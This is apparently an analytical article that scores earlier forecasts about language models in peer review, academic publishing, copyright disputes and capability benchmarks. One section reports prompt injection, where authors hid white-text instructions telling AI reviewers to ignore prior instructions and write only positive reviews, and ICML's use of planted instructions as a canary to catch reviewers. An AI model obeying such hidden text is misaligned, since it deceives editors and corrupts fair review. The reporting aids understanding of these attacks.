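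The forecast of adoption was therefore partly right. Models entered peer review within two years, but through individual reviewers, often against the wishes of the editors and publishers who were expected to lead the change. Some organisers followed, including ICLR, which used language models to screen papers before review in 2026. This fits the prediction that models would check parts of a paper. The suggestion that editors would use models to find reviewers can't be scored, because the forecast was only that they "might", and conferences rarely disclose such automation. Conferences had also been using other software to match papers to reviewers since 2010.

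### Trials of official use

Conference organisers, rather than commercial publishers, ran the largest trials. At ICLR 2025, a model commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built the system from several copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and described it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The system read each review alongside the paper, looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and sent the reviewer optional suggestions.

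The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was the revised one preferred it in 89 of 100 cases, though these cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The effect across all eligible reviews was small. They grew by an average of 14 words more than the others, and acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

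The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used an AI system to write one clearly labelled review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. Each paper also received at least two reviews by people. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It did not give scores or replace any human reviewers.

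For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) collected 5,834 survey responses, about a third on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed how they saw the paper. Because every paper in the pilot received an AI review, the study could not test whether these reviews affected decisions.

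ICML could test the effect of its two policies because it randomly placed 1,686 papers under the ban, a tenth of those whose authors had said either policy was acceptable. It accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest of that group. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively, and reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

This doesn't mean that using a model has no effect on a reviewer's score, because many reviewers ignored the ban and others didn't use what the looser policy allowed. Let *D* be the difference in average score between reviewers under the two policies, and *a* the difference in the share who used a model. If the policy affects scores only through that use, the effect of using a model is

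*D* / *a*

Kim and colleagues also compared randomly assigned reviewers of the same 940 papers. The difference in score was 0.002 points, but the true value could plausibly have been as high as 0.071. Pangram classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4% of those under the looser policy, which makes *a* about 0.13. At that value, using a model could raise a score by as much as 0.55 points. The survey, which also counted uses that leave no trace in the text, suggests that *a* is about 0.69, which lowers the limit to 0.10 points. The choice of policy evidently made little difference to which papers were accepted. Neither policy allowed a model to judge the papers, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of allowing that.

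### Conservative or generous

A reviewer can be conservative by being hard to please or by preferring familiar work. Language models are easier to please than human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Reviewers built on a GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and those built on Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Some models also write more enthusiastically. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

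The patent analogy was misleading here because machine reviewers tend to approve too much, whereas the examiners of 1836 caused trouble by rejecting almost every application as not new enough.

The evidence on novelty is closer to the forecast. The most frequent complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers into which a language model had inserted flaws. It caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. A simpler, single-prompt system caught 26% of the flaws in significance, so better engineering has reduced this weakness. However, spotting an exaggerated claim is easier than recognising a real breakthrough that looks odd at first.

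*LLM-REVal* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It simulated repeated rounds of review and revision, and examined human-written papers that the AI reviewers kept rejecting. ICLR's human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them. The AI reviewers also favoured papers written by language models. When people judged 15 pairs of papers with the largest gaps in AI scores, they preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the machine-written one in 33%. These samples are small, and a middling score doesn't show that a paper is novel.

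Machine reviews are also unusually uniform. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores but at 0.49 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Claude reviewers asked "how does the method handle" something in 21.7% of papers, while no stock phrase appeared in even 1% of human reviews. Yet machine reviews often raise the same points as human ones. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's points by 31% for Nature journals and 39% for ICLR, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap. Machine reviews seem to differ from human ones more in how they weigh a paper's faults than in which faults they identify.

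Human judgement is a noisy standard for comparison. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A low correlation with human scores therefore doesn't prove that a model's scores are wrong.

The comparison with school tests has proved the most accurate. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without human supervision, using an AI review of each. The rewriting raised the papers' scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points, although the model had done no new research, and made the papers more alike. Authors who expect an AI to review their papers would have a reason to do the same, just as teachers had a reason to teach to the test.

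The forecast that AI reviews would be conservative is partly right. AI reviewers are weak on novelty and apply similar standards to very different papers, but they give generous scores. Nobody has shown that they have slowed the recognition of new ideas in any field. Researchers could test this by taking old papers that later proved important and having them reviewed by models trained only on earlier texts.

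### Trust among scientists and the public

Scientists are divided about AI in peer review. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. In the AAAI pilot, however, 61.5% of respondents expected such reviews to be useful in future and 14.5% did not. At ICML, authors insisted on reviewers who used no language model for 29% of papers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘polarised’ over use of AI in peer review* (2025) reported that 41% of respondents to IOP Publishing's poll saw benefits, up from 12% in an earlier poll, and that roughly as many people were negative as positive.

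The Michigan report correctly predicted that machine evaluation would "generate controversy among scientists", though this was not a bold prediction. Its stronger forecast, of a crisis of trust, can't be scored because it was conditional on publishers building models to replace peer review. The largest experiments so far have come from scientists' own conferences, which kept human reviewers. ICML surveyed its reviewers before writing its policies and let authors choose between the policies. The Michigan group's reasoning from the Patent Office implies that scientists should be less resistant to a system they choose than to one imposed on them.

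The forecast about public trust can't be scored either. The trials and surveys collected opinions from authors, reviewers and editors, not from the public. Most people have no way of knowing whether a model helped review a study they read about in the news. Researchers could test the forecast fairly by describing the same finding to two groups, telling only one that an AI had reviewed it, and comparing how much each group believed it.

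### Hidden instructions

In 2025 *Nature* reported that some authors had hidden messages to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, for instance in white text on a white background. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) quotes one in which an author told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write only a positive review. Human readers don't see the hidden text, but a language model receives it with the rest of the manuscript and may follow it. Most conferences forbid this technique, called prompt injection, and reject papers in which they find it.

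The Michigan group, which had studied how institutions behave, expected scientists to adapt to a machine's standards, but its report didn't mention that they might give the machine instructions. Computer security specialists, who had studied how the software could fail, came closer. Baumann and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2023 on manipulating the software that conferences use to process papers, so the general weakness was known before chatbots began reviewing.

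ICML's organisers later used the same trick to catch reviewers. In the papers covered by the ban, they hid instructions for any language model to include two phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, then searched the reviews for them and checked each match by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

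ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reported that the organisers had caught 506 reviewers breaking a ban on using language models, 51 of whom had used one in more than half of their reviews. Many reviewers were also authors, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a penalty. But they flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, far fewer than the survey would suggest. The method catches only reviewers who upload the whole file and leave the planted phrases in their reviews.

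### More papers than reviewers can handle

Okerlund and colleagues saw language models as a possible answer to the shortage of reviewers. They also expected more papers reporting correlations, but they didn't consider whether the models would therefore make the shortage worse.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 in 2023 | 24,661 in 2026 |
| AAAI | About 15,000 in 2025 | More than 30,000 in 2026 |
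| ICLR | About 20,000 in 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 |
| STOC | About 800 in 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |

The first three are AI conferences, and they would probably have grown anyway as more people entered the field. Language models add to the pressure on peer review. *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (ICLR, 2025) described possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, some of them reworded by a model. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference. At the same ratio, it would need about 55,000 for 2027.

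STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, gives clearer evidence because it had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the committee changed its rules because AI tools had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or the field. This differs from the trade in fake papers because the results may be correct and valuable. The committee worried that it could not discuss so many papers properly, that many would be mediocre, and that authors could not answer questions about their own work.

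The committee also made its own forecast, calling 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable expectation and saying there might be many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665, even with the rules in place, so the range was slightly too low. The forecast was still useful because it gave a number and a deadline and was based partly on recent growth of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences.

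Under the new rules, each author can submit at most five papers, which carry the author's name and are open for anyone to read. STOC's call for papers also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI but not to have it give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. The limit of five restrains prolific authors but can do little about growth from new authors. The video requirement applies to everyone, though it favours confident speakers.

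STOC's reviewers may now use language models too, with the authors' consent, to check proofs and search earlier work. Submissions are public, which removes the common objection that uploading a paper to a chatbot breaks confidentiality. The committee expects reviewers to judge the papers themselves and disclose how they used AI. Pressure on reviewers has led to official use of the models, as the Michigan group expected, but much of the new pressure came from the models. FOCS, a similar conference in the same field, discussed changes to its review process in November 2026, and *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is collecting proposals until January.

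## Forecasts about publishers' control of text

Okerlund and colleagues at the University of Michigan thought scientists would distrust machine reviewers partly because academic publishers would build them. These publishers own most recent research papers, and the group expected them to use language models to gain more money and power from that ownership.

According to Okerlund and colleagues, developers in 2022 trained their models mostly on text that was free to read online, which left out most recent journal articles. They wrote that a publisher could train a model on its own articles, and that scientists would prefer it because it would be the most up to date. Universities were cancelling expensive journal subscriptions at the time, but might have to keep paying to use the publisher's model. The publisher could bundle the model with its other services, or offer it only to universities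 that bought all its journals. This would weaken the open access movement, which wants research papers to be free to read, because its supporters had less money to build models.

The group thought publishers were "less likely" to sell their articles to technology companies, because that would make the text "essentially available to everyone". In the Scientific American interview, Parthasarathy said publishers might strike licensing deals but would more likely try to keep control. The group expected scientists to respond by building "grassroots" models from donated papers, and to have trouble finding enough text.

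| Forecast of April 2022 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers would build their own language models | Partly right | Elsevier built AI research assistants, but its latest one uses other companies' models |
| Publishers were less likely to sell their text to technology companies | Wrong | Several large publishers did so within about two years |
| Publishers would tie their models to journal subscriptions | Cannot be scored | The report said only that they "could" or "might" |
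| Language models would hurt the open access movement | Cannot be scored | The report named no measure, and other causes affect open access too |
| Scientists would build grassroots models to resist publishers | Partly right | They built open tools, but there is little sign that resistance was the reason |
| Those models would be short of text | Partly right | Paywalled articles are out of reach, but tens of millions of papers are open |

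### Seeds, downloads and genes

The group based this argument on companies that had used technology to protect a monopoly. It wrote that Monsanto, an American seed company, had put a "terminator gene" into its crops so that farmers could not replant the seeds. It also described how JSTOR, a digital library of journals, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to trace and stop mass downloads by the activist Aaron Swartz, whom prosecutors later charged.

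The Monsanto example is inaccurate. The company promised in 1999 not to sell seeds with such a gene, and it used patents and contracts to stop farmers from replanting. If the group had started from what Monsanto did, it might have given more weight to the possibility that publishers would also use contracts to limit what buyers could do with the text they bought.

The third case, Myriad Genetics, was the basis for the forecast about grassroots models. Myriad had a near-monopoly on American tests for mutations in the BRCA genes, which are linked to breast and ovarian cancer. It lost the monopoly in 2013, after patients, doctors and scientists contested its patents. But doctors still preferred its test because Myriad had a private database of what each mutation meant for patients. Scientists who tried to build a public database had to rely on word of mouth and voluntary contributions, and could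 not match Myriad's.

This analogy is better, but Myriad's data existed nowhere else. A publisher sells the same article to many libraries, authors often post free copies, and pirate websites distribute others, so a technology company that wanted the text did not always need the publisher.

### Licensing deals

Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, signed a $10 million deal in 2024 that gave Microsoft access to part of its library to train language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025). Its parent company, Informa, sold $75 million of one-off access to data that year. Bloomsbury, another British publisher, said it was looking for AI deals for its academic books.

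Wiley has disclosed the most. Its income from AI licences rose from $23 million in its 2024 financial year to about $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026 (Hershberger, 2026, *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply*). One $20 million deal included other publishers' content, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). In the quarter ending in July 2025, AI licences brought Wiley's research division $16 million, almost 6% of its sales.

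Most of this money comes from single payments, so it could fall once technology companies have the archives they want. Only $8 million of Wiley's AI income in 2026 was recurring, although this was up from $1 million a year earlier and the company expected it to double or triple. Still, licensing has become normal. Library Learning Space (2026) summarised a report in which Britain's Publishers Association expected every major British academic publisher to be in the AI licensing market by the end of 2026. The association represents the sellers and argues that this market is already established, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

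The group had called licensing deals only "less likely", so a single deal would have been weak evidence against its forecast, but several of the largest publishers signed them. The group's reasoning was also mistaken, because it had treated licensing and keeping control as alternatives, and publishers managed to do both. Wiley described its contracts as non-exclusive and limited in duration and in the rights they granted, The Bookseller reported. The first two covered older articles and books, mostly published at least three years earlier. Wiley could therefore sell the same text to several technology companies while libraries went on paying for new research. The contracts did fit the group's reasoning in one respect, since it had expected public models to contain slightly older science than publishers' own models.

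The Michigan report mentioned a related source of income, saying that journals "may" charge developers who used university subscriptions to collect articles for training. The group had thought of developers as customers, but the statement is too tentative to count as a correct forecast.

Parthasarathy had expected scientists to object if publishers kept their text to themselves. Instead, authors criticised Wiley and Taylor & Francis for licensing their work without telling them. They had little power to stop it, because academics usually sign their copyright over to the journal. Parthasarathy was right that publishers' ownership would cause resentment, but did not anticipate that authors would resent publishers for selling access to their work.

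### Research assistants on borrowed models

Elsevier, the world's largest academic publisher, has put AI into its products, as the Michigan group expected. In November 2025 it introduced LeapSpace, a research assistant that builds on its earlier ScienceDirect AI and Scopus AI, according to Information Today's *Elsevier Launched LeapSpace, an AI-Assisted Workspace to Accelerate Research and Discovery*. Scientists can use it to investigate a topic, assess evidence and find experts.

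LeapSpace chooses among several language models depending on the task, and some of them belong to other companies. Elsevier keeps users' data in a protected environment and does not allow public models to be trained on it. A tool like this usually works by retrieval, in which software searches a collection of articles for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question. The model can then answer from text it never saw in training, so a publisher can rent a general model and keep its articles on its own servers.

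The group wrote in its own report that only a handful of large technology companies could afford to develop language models, so it could have seen a problem with its forecast. In the interview, Parthasarathy predicted that publishers would adapt general models and let them search the full text of their papers, which was closer to what happened.

LeapSpace also draws on other publishers' work, covering over 100 million peer-reviewed articles from more than 7,000 publishers, according to IT Brief UK's *LeapSpace launches to advance trusted AI-driven scientific research* (2025). The Michigan group had pictured publishers using their own collections against one another and against their customers. But scientists want the relevant papers regardless of who published them, so an assistant limited to one company's journals would be much less useful. Elsevier could still gain power if scientists rely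 on it to reach other publishers' papers. Judging that would require knowing how many universities buy LeapSpace, what they pay, and how easily they could switch to a competitor.

### Open access

Universities have kept paying the large publishers. British universities concluded negotiations with the five biggest in December 2025, and the deals include a trial that removes per-article fees at some journals, according to Times Higher Education's *UK publishing deals with ‘big five’ hailed as ‘key milestone’* (2025). Under a "read-and-publish" agreement, a university pays for access to journals and for its own researchers to publish open access in them. Wiley's agreements of this kind cover more than 3,500 institutions in 45 countries, according to Research Information's *Wiley tops 125 global transformational agreements*.

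This makes the forecast hard to score even in principle. The Michigan group treated free access to papers and the weakening of publishers as a single cause, but read-and-publish agreements make more papers free while the same companies keep collecting the money. There is also no sign that universities signed these agreements because of AI tools, and publishers were already moving to them before 2022.

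Language models have affected open access in a way the forecast did not mention. Developers use bots to copy text from the archives where universities and scientists post free papers. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90% of the members who replied reported aggressive bots, which often caused slowdowns or outages. Small archives pay for this traffic, while paywalled publishers can charge developers for the same kind of access.

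Companies are not always free to train on papers that cost nothing to read, either. Many of these papers carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text on conditions such as naming the author. Authors Alliance's *Surprise* (2026) explained that courts have not settled whether these licences permit training. A reader's comment on that article quoted Elsevier's terms for papers under a non-commercial licence, which give Elsevier alone the right to license commercial uses. An author might choose such a licence to stop companies profiting from a paper, but the publisher could still sell commercial rights to it.

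Scientists did build open alternatives. The best example is OpenScholar, a research assistant from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which searches about 45 million open access papers. Its creators released the model and the code. It can't search paywalled articles, but it has far more text than the Myriad analogy would lead one to expect, because researchers had been posting free papers for decades before anyone wanted them for a language model. The group had also recommended, through Parthasarathy, that the US National Science Foundation support a model trained on all publicly available research, so it did not consider the problem hopeless.

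### Copyright

The whole forecast depended on publishers being able to keep their text out of other companies' models. The Michigan report mentioned copyright in a single line, which said that developers crawled the web "judiciously to stay on the right side of copyright laws". Some developers did not do this. In 2025 the American judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites.

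American disputes over training depend mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair. The table shows where the main cases stood in late 2026.

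| Case | Ruling on training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic (*Bartz*) | Fair use, but collecting pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Authors v. Meta (*Kadrey*) | Fair use, because the authors presented too little evidence of harm | Other claims continue |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Not fair use | Decided on appeal, September 2026 |
| New York Times, Authors Guild and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Judge considering whether to decide without a trial |
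| Elsevier and others v. Meta | None yet | Assigned as a case related to *Kadrey*, October 2026 |

A judge gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The money compensates for pirated copies, not for training, since Alsup had ruled that training on books was legal.

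According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge in the Meta case thought that training would usually not be fair use, and that Meta won because the authors suing it had argued their case poorly. The two trial courts therefore reached the same result on training but disagreed about the general rule.

Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first American appeal to decide whether training on copyrighted text was fair use. Ross had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, and trained it with questions based on Westlaw's short summaries of court decisions. The judges found that 2,243 of the summaries were protected by copyright and that Ross had copied them for much the same purpose as Westlaw's, to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from ten million freely available court decisions. Westlaw's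 summaries were quicker to use, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

Ross's tool did not write text, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. But lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. That reasoning could help a publisher that sells its own research assistant, because the publisher can argue that a rival tool trained on its articles substitutes for its product. The argument is harder to make against a general chatbot, since most people don't use one in place of a journal.

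Publishers' licences have become evidence in court. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counted 56 briefs from outside parties in the OpenAI case. Copyright Alliance (2026) argued for the rights holders that robust markets for AI licences exist. If so, a developer that trains without paying deprives publishers of income, which counts against the developer under the fourth fair use factor. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replied that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses, that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't prove a wider market, and that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible.

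The argument from lost licence fees is circular, because a publisher loses those fees only if developers need a licence, which is the question before the court. Sag's point about scale is stronger for the web as a whole than for science, where a few large companies own many of the articles and have shown that they can sell them in bulk. If publishers had refused to license their text, as the Michigan group expected, they would have kept it scarcer but had less evidence of a market to show a judge.

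Three groups that usually argue for wider access to research supported OpenAI and Microsoft: the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors who want their work widely read. The Association of American Publishers supported the other side. The US government also backed the two companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

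In May 2026 Elsevier, four other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta, accusing it of training its Llama models on pirated and scraped copies of their works. This suit matters most for science because it is the first such claim that a scientific publisher has joined. The plaintiffs' examples include five of Elsevier's journal articles, one of which reports publicly funded research and is free to read online. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised to fight "aggressively" and pointed out that courts have found that training can be fair use. The case has since moved to the judge who decided *Kadrey*, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026).

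If the accusation is true, much of the text that the Michigan group thought publishers could withhold was already reaching a general model without their consent. Academics also disagree about the suit. *Researchers don't want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier* (Hochstrasser, 2026) reports that David Hansen, the director of Authors Alliance, fears a settlement that lets Meta train on licensed Elsevier articles with little benefit to the people who wrote them. Authors who gave Elsevier their copyright would not belong to the group Elsevier claims to represent, so they could not opt out. *'Open season' on scholars' rights if Elsevier loses Meta fight* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that other experts thought a victory for Meta would be worse and would mean "open season" on scholars' rights over their work.

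A broad ruling for the technology companies would lower the prices publishers can charge, though developers might still pay for clean files and for new articles behind a paywall. A broad ruling for the publishers would favour developers that can afford licences. This could concentrate knowledge in roughly the way the Michigan group feared, though in the hands of technology firms as well as publishers.

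### Magazines, books and web pages

Outside science, the main problem was the volume of new text. Clarkesworld, an American science-fiction magazine that pays for stories and takes submissions from anyone, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. It had received about 500 machine-written stories that month and about 700 by people. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed websites and videos that promoted such submissions as easy money. The magazine reopened in March but still had to find and reject machine-written stories.

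Most of the stories were bad, but that hardly mattered to the people who sent them. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story. If a sender valued a few minutes with a chatbot at $1, selling one story in 600 would be enough to break even on average, but an editor would have to look at all 600. The senders may have misjudged even those odds, but each lost almost nothing by trying.

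Amazon faced a similar problem with self-published books. In September 2023 it limited each account to three new titles a day and began requiring authors to tell the company when AI had written the text, though they didn't have to tell readers. An account can still publish more than a thousand books a year, so the limit stops only the most extreme bulk publishing.

Nobody has a reliable count of machine-written books. In 2025 Originality.ai, which sells a detector, classified 82% of 558 recent herbal-remedy books on Amazon as probably machine-written, but that subject attracts people looking for quick sales, so the result is weak evidence about novels or history. Graphite, a marketing firm, used a detector on a sample of English-language web articles and estimated that about half of new articles were mostly machine-written by late 2024, after which the share stopped rising. *AI use in American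 newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found that about 9% of newspaper articles in the summer of 2025 were at least partly machine-written. The lower share in newspapers is consistent with machine text being most common where no editor reviews it. None of these figures measures how many people read the text.

OpenAI came closest to forecasting the wave of machine-written submissions to publishers. It listed spam among the possible misuses of GPT-2 in February 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues later warned about an interface for producing text in bulk. But both warnings concerned deceptive messages and floods of posts, and a bad short story sent to a magazine does not clearly fit either description. The Michigan group predicted that people would try harder to check whether writers "really" wrote their articles and books, and Amazon's disclosure rule and Clarkesworld's screening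 fit that forecast. However, the group expected the pressure to come from writers who hid the help they got from models, not from people who had never tried to write before.

None of the main forecasts of 2019 to 2022 mentioned that an editor might have to stop reading submissions. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included the idea needed to predict this when it pointed out that a propagandist must still pay somebody to check what the model writes. People who sent machine-written stories to the magazine Clarkesworld avoided that cost by leaving the checking to its editors.

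## Forecasts of what the models would be able to do

Every forecast of a technology's effects depends on an assumption about what the technology will be able to do. The Michigan group, for example, based its forecasts about translation and citations on the assumption that language models would keep faults that developers soon reduced.

The early reports mostly described language models as machines that recombine old text. That description was good enough for predictions about polishing English or writing propaganda, and it led the Michigan group to expect that AI reviewers would be slow to recognise new ideas. But it gave forecasters little reason to discuss models that write software, prove theorems or carry out research. Those abilities have had their own effects, such as the doubling of submissions to the theory conference STOC.

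Many specialists shared this picture. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalled in *On being wrong about AI* (2023) being ridiculed for taking GPT-3 seriously. Critics told him it was just a "stochastic parrot", a program that repeats patterns from its training text without understanding them. Even in 2023, many of his academic colleagues were confident that progress would stall once developers ran out of internet text, and that the models would never produce fundamentally new ideas.

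A few people did attach numbers or dates to what the models would be able to do.

### A contest on two difficult tests

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

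Two of the tests suited language models. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, so guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests and is not multiple choice. Computer science students who tried a sample of MATH by hand scored between 40% and 90%. In 2021 the best models scored 44% on MMLU and 6.9% on MATH.

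| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying pictures altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that both language results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' ranges. The forecasters had expected scores on MATH to rise by 5.8 percentage points, but the scores rose by 43.4. They had predicted a score of 52% for June 2025, and a model almost reached that three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that prediction surprisingly high.

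The designers of MATH had not expected such rapid progress either. *Language models surprised us*, a Planned Obsolescence article by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra with the journalist Kelsey Piper, quotes the designers' observation that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. They thought substantial progress would need new algorithms as well as larger models.

Nearly all the gain on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, which appeared just before the deadline. The best result published before it was about 7%. If Google had waited a week, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Judging a forecast by a single date is therefore harsh when progress comes in jumps, although a forecaster who expected jumps could have given a wider range.

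Hypermind's software limited how wide some ranges could be, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%.

Forecasts improved after this surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own estimates for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored them by where the results fell in his predicted range, with the 50th percentile being his middle estimate. The best MATH score that counted under the rules was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt.

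Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. In July 2022 their middle estimate for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months, ending on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. They gave forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers.

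By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts are those who worked in the relevant field.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
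| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. Under the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters' result on that question is

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

The experts' forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84. They thought a gold medal was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score is only a little better because both groups considered it very unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

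The superforecasters gave low probabilities to four outcomes that all happened, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single miss. If their probabilities were correct and the outcomes were independent, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 tries. But the same improvements in language models helped with all four, so it is fairer to treat the misses as one large mistake about the pace of progress.

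That mistake seems to have begun in the tournament's first stage, when the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to foresee Minerva, which came out around the time those answers were due. They raised their estimates considerably in the final stage, but not by enough.

Both groups also underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. In their 2023 article, Cotra and Piper expected a single run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

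The tournament's longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) exists. AI experts gave 9%, but only five answered. In Hadshar and the institute's summary of the teams' reasoning, one side argued that the new models were improving very quickly, and the other replied that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", as happened on the four questions in the table.

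### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. It gives few probabilities, but he was trying to describe the most realistic future he could, so its main events can be scored as forecasts.

| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022, companies adapt large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
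| In 2024, excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong | ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 |
| In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Partly right | Meta's Cicero was among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| By 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Right | ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users |
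| By 2026, AI assistants do serious economic work | Right | Companies sell agents that write software and take on continuing tasks |
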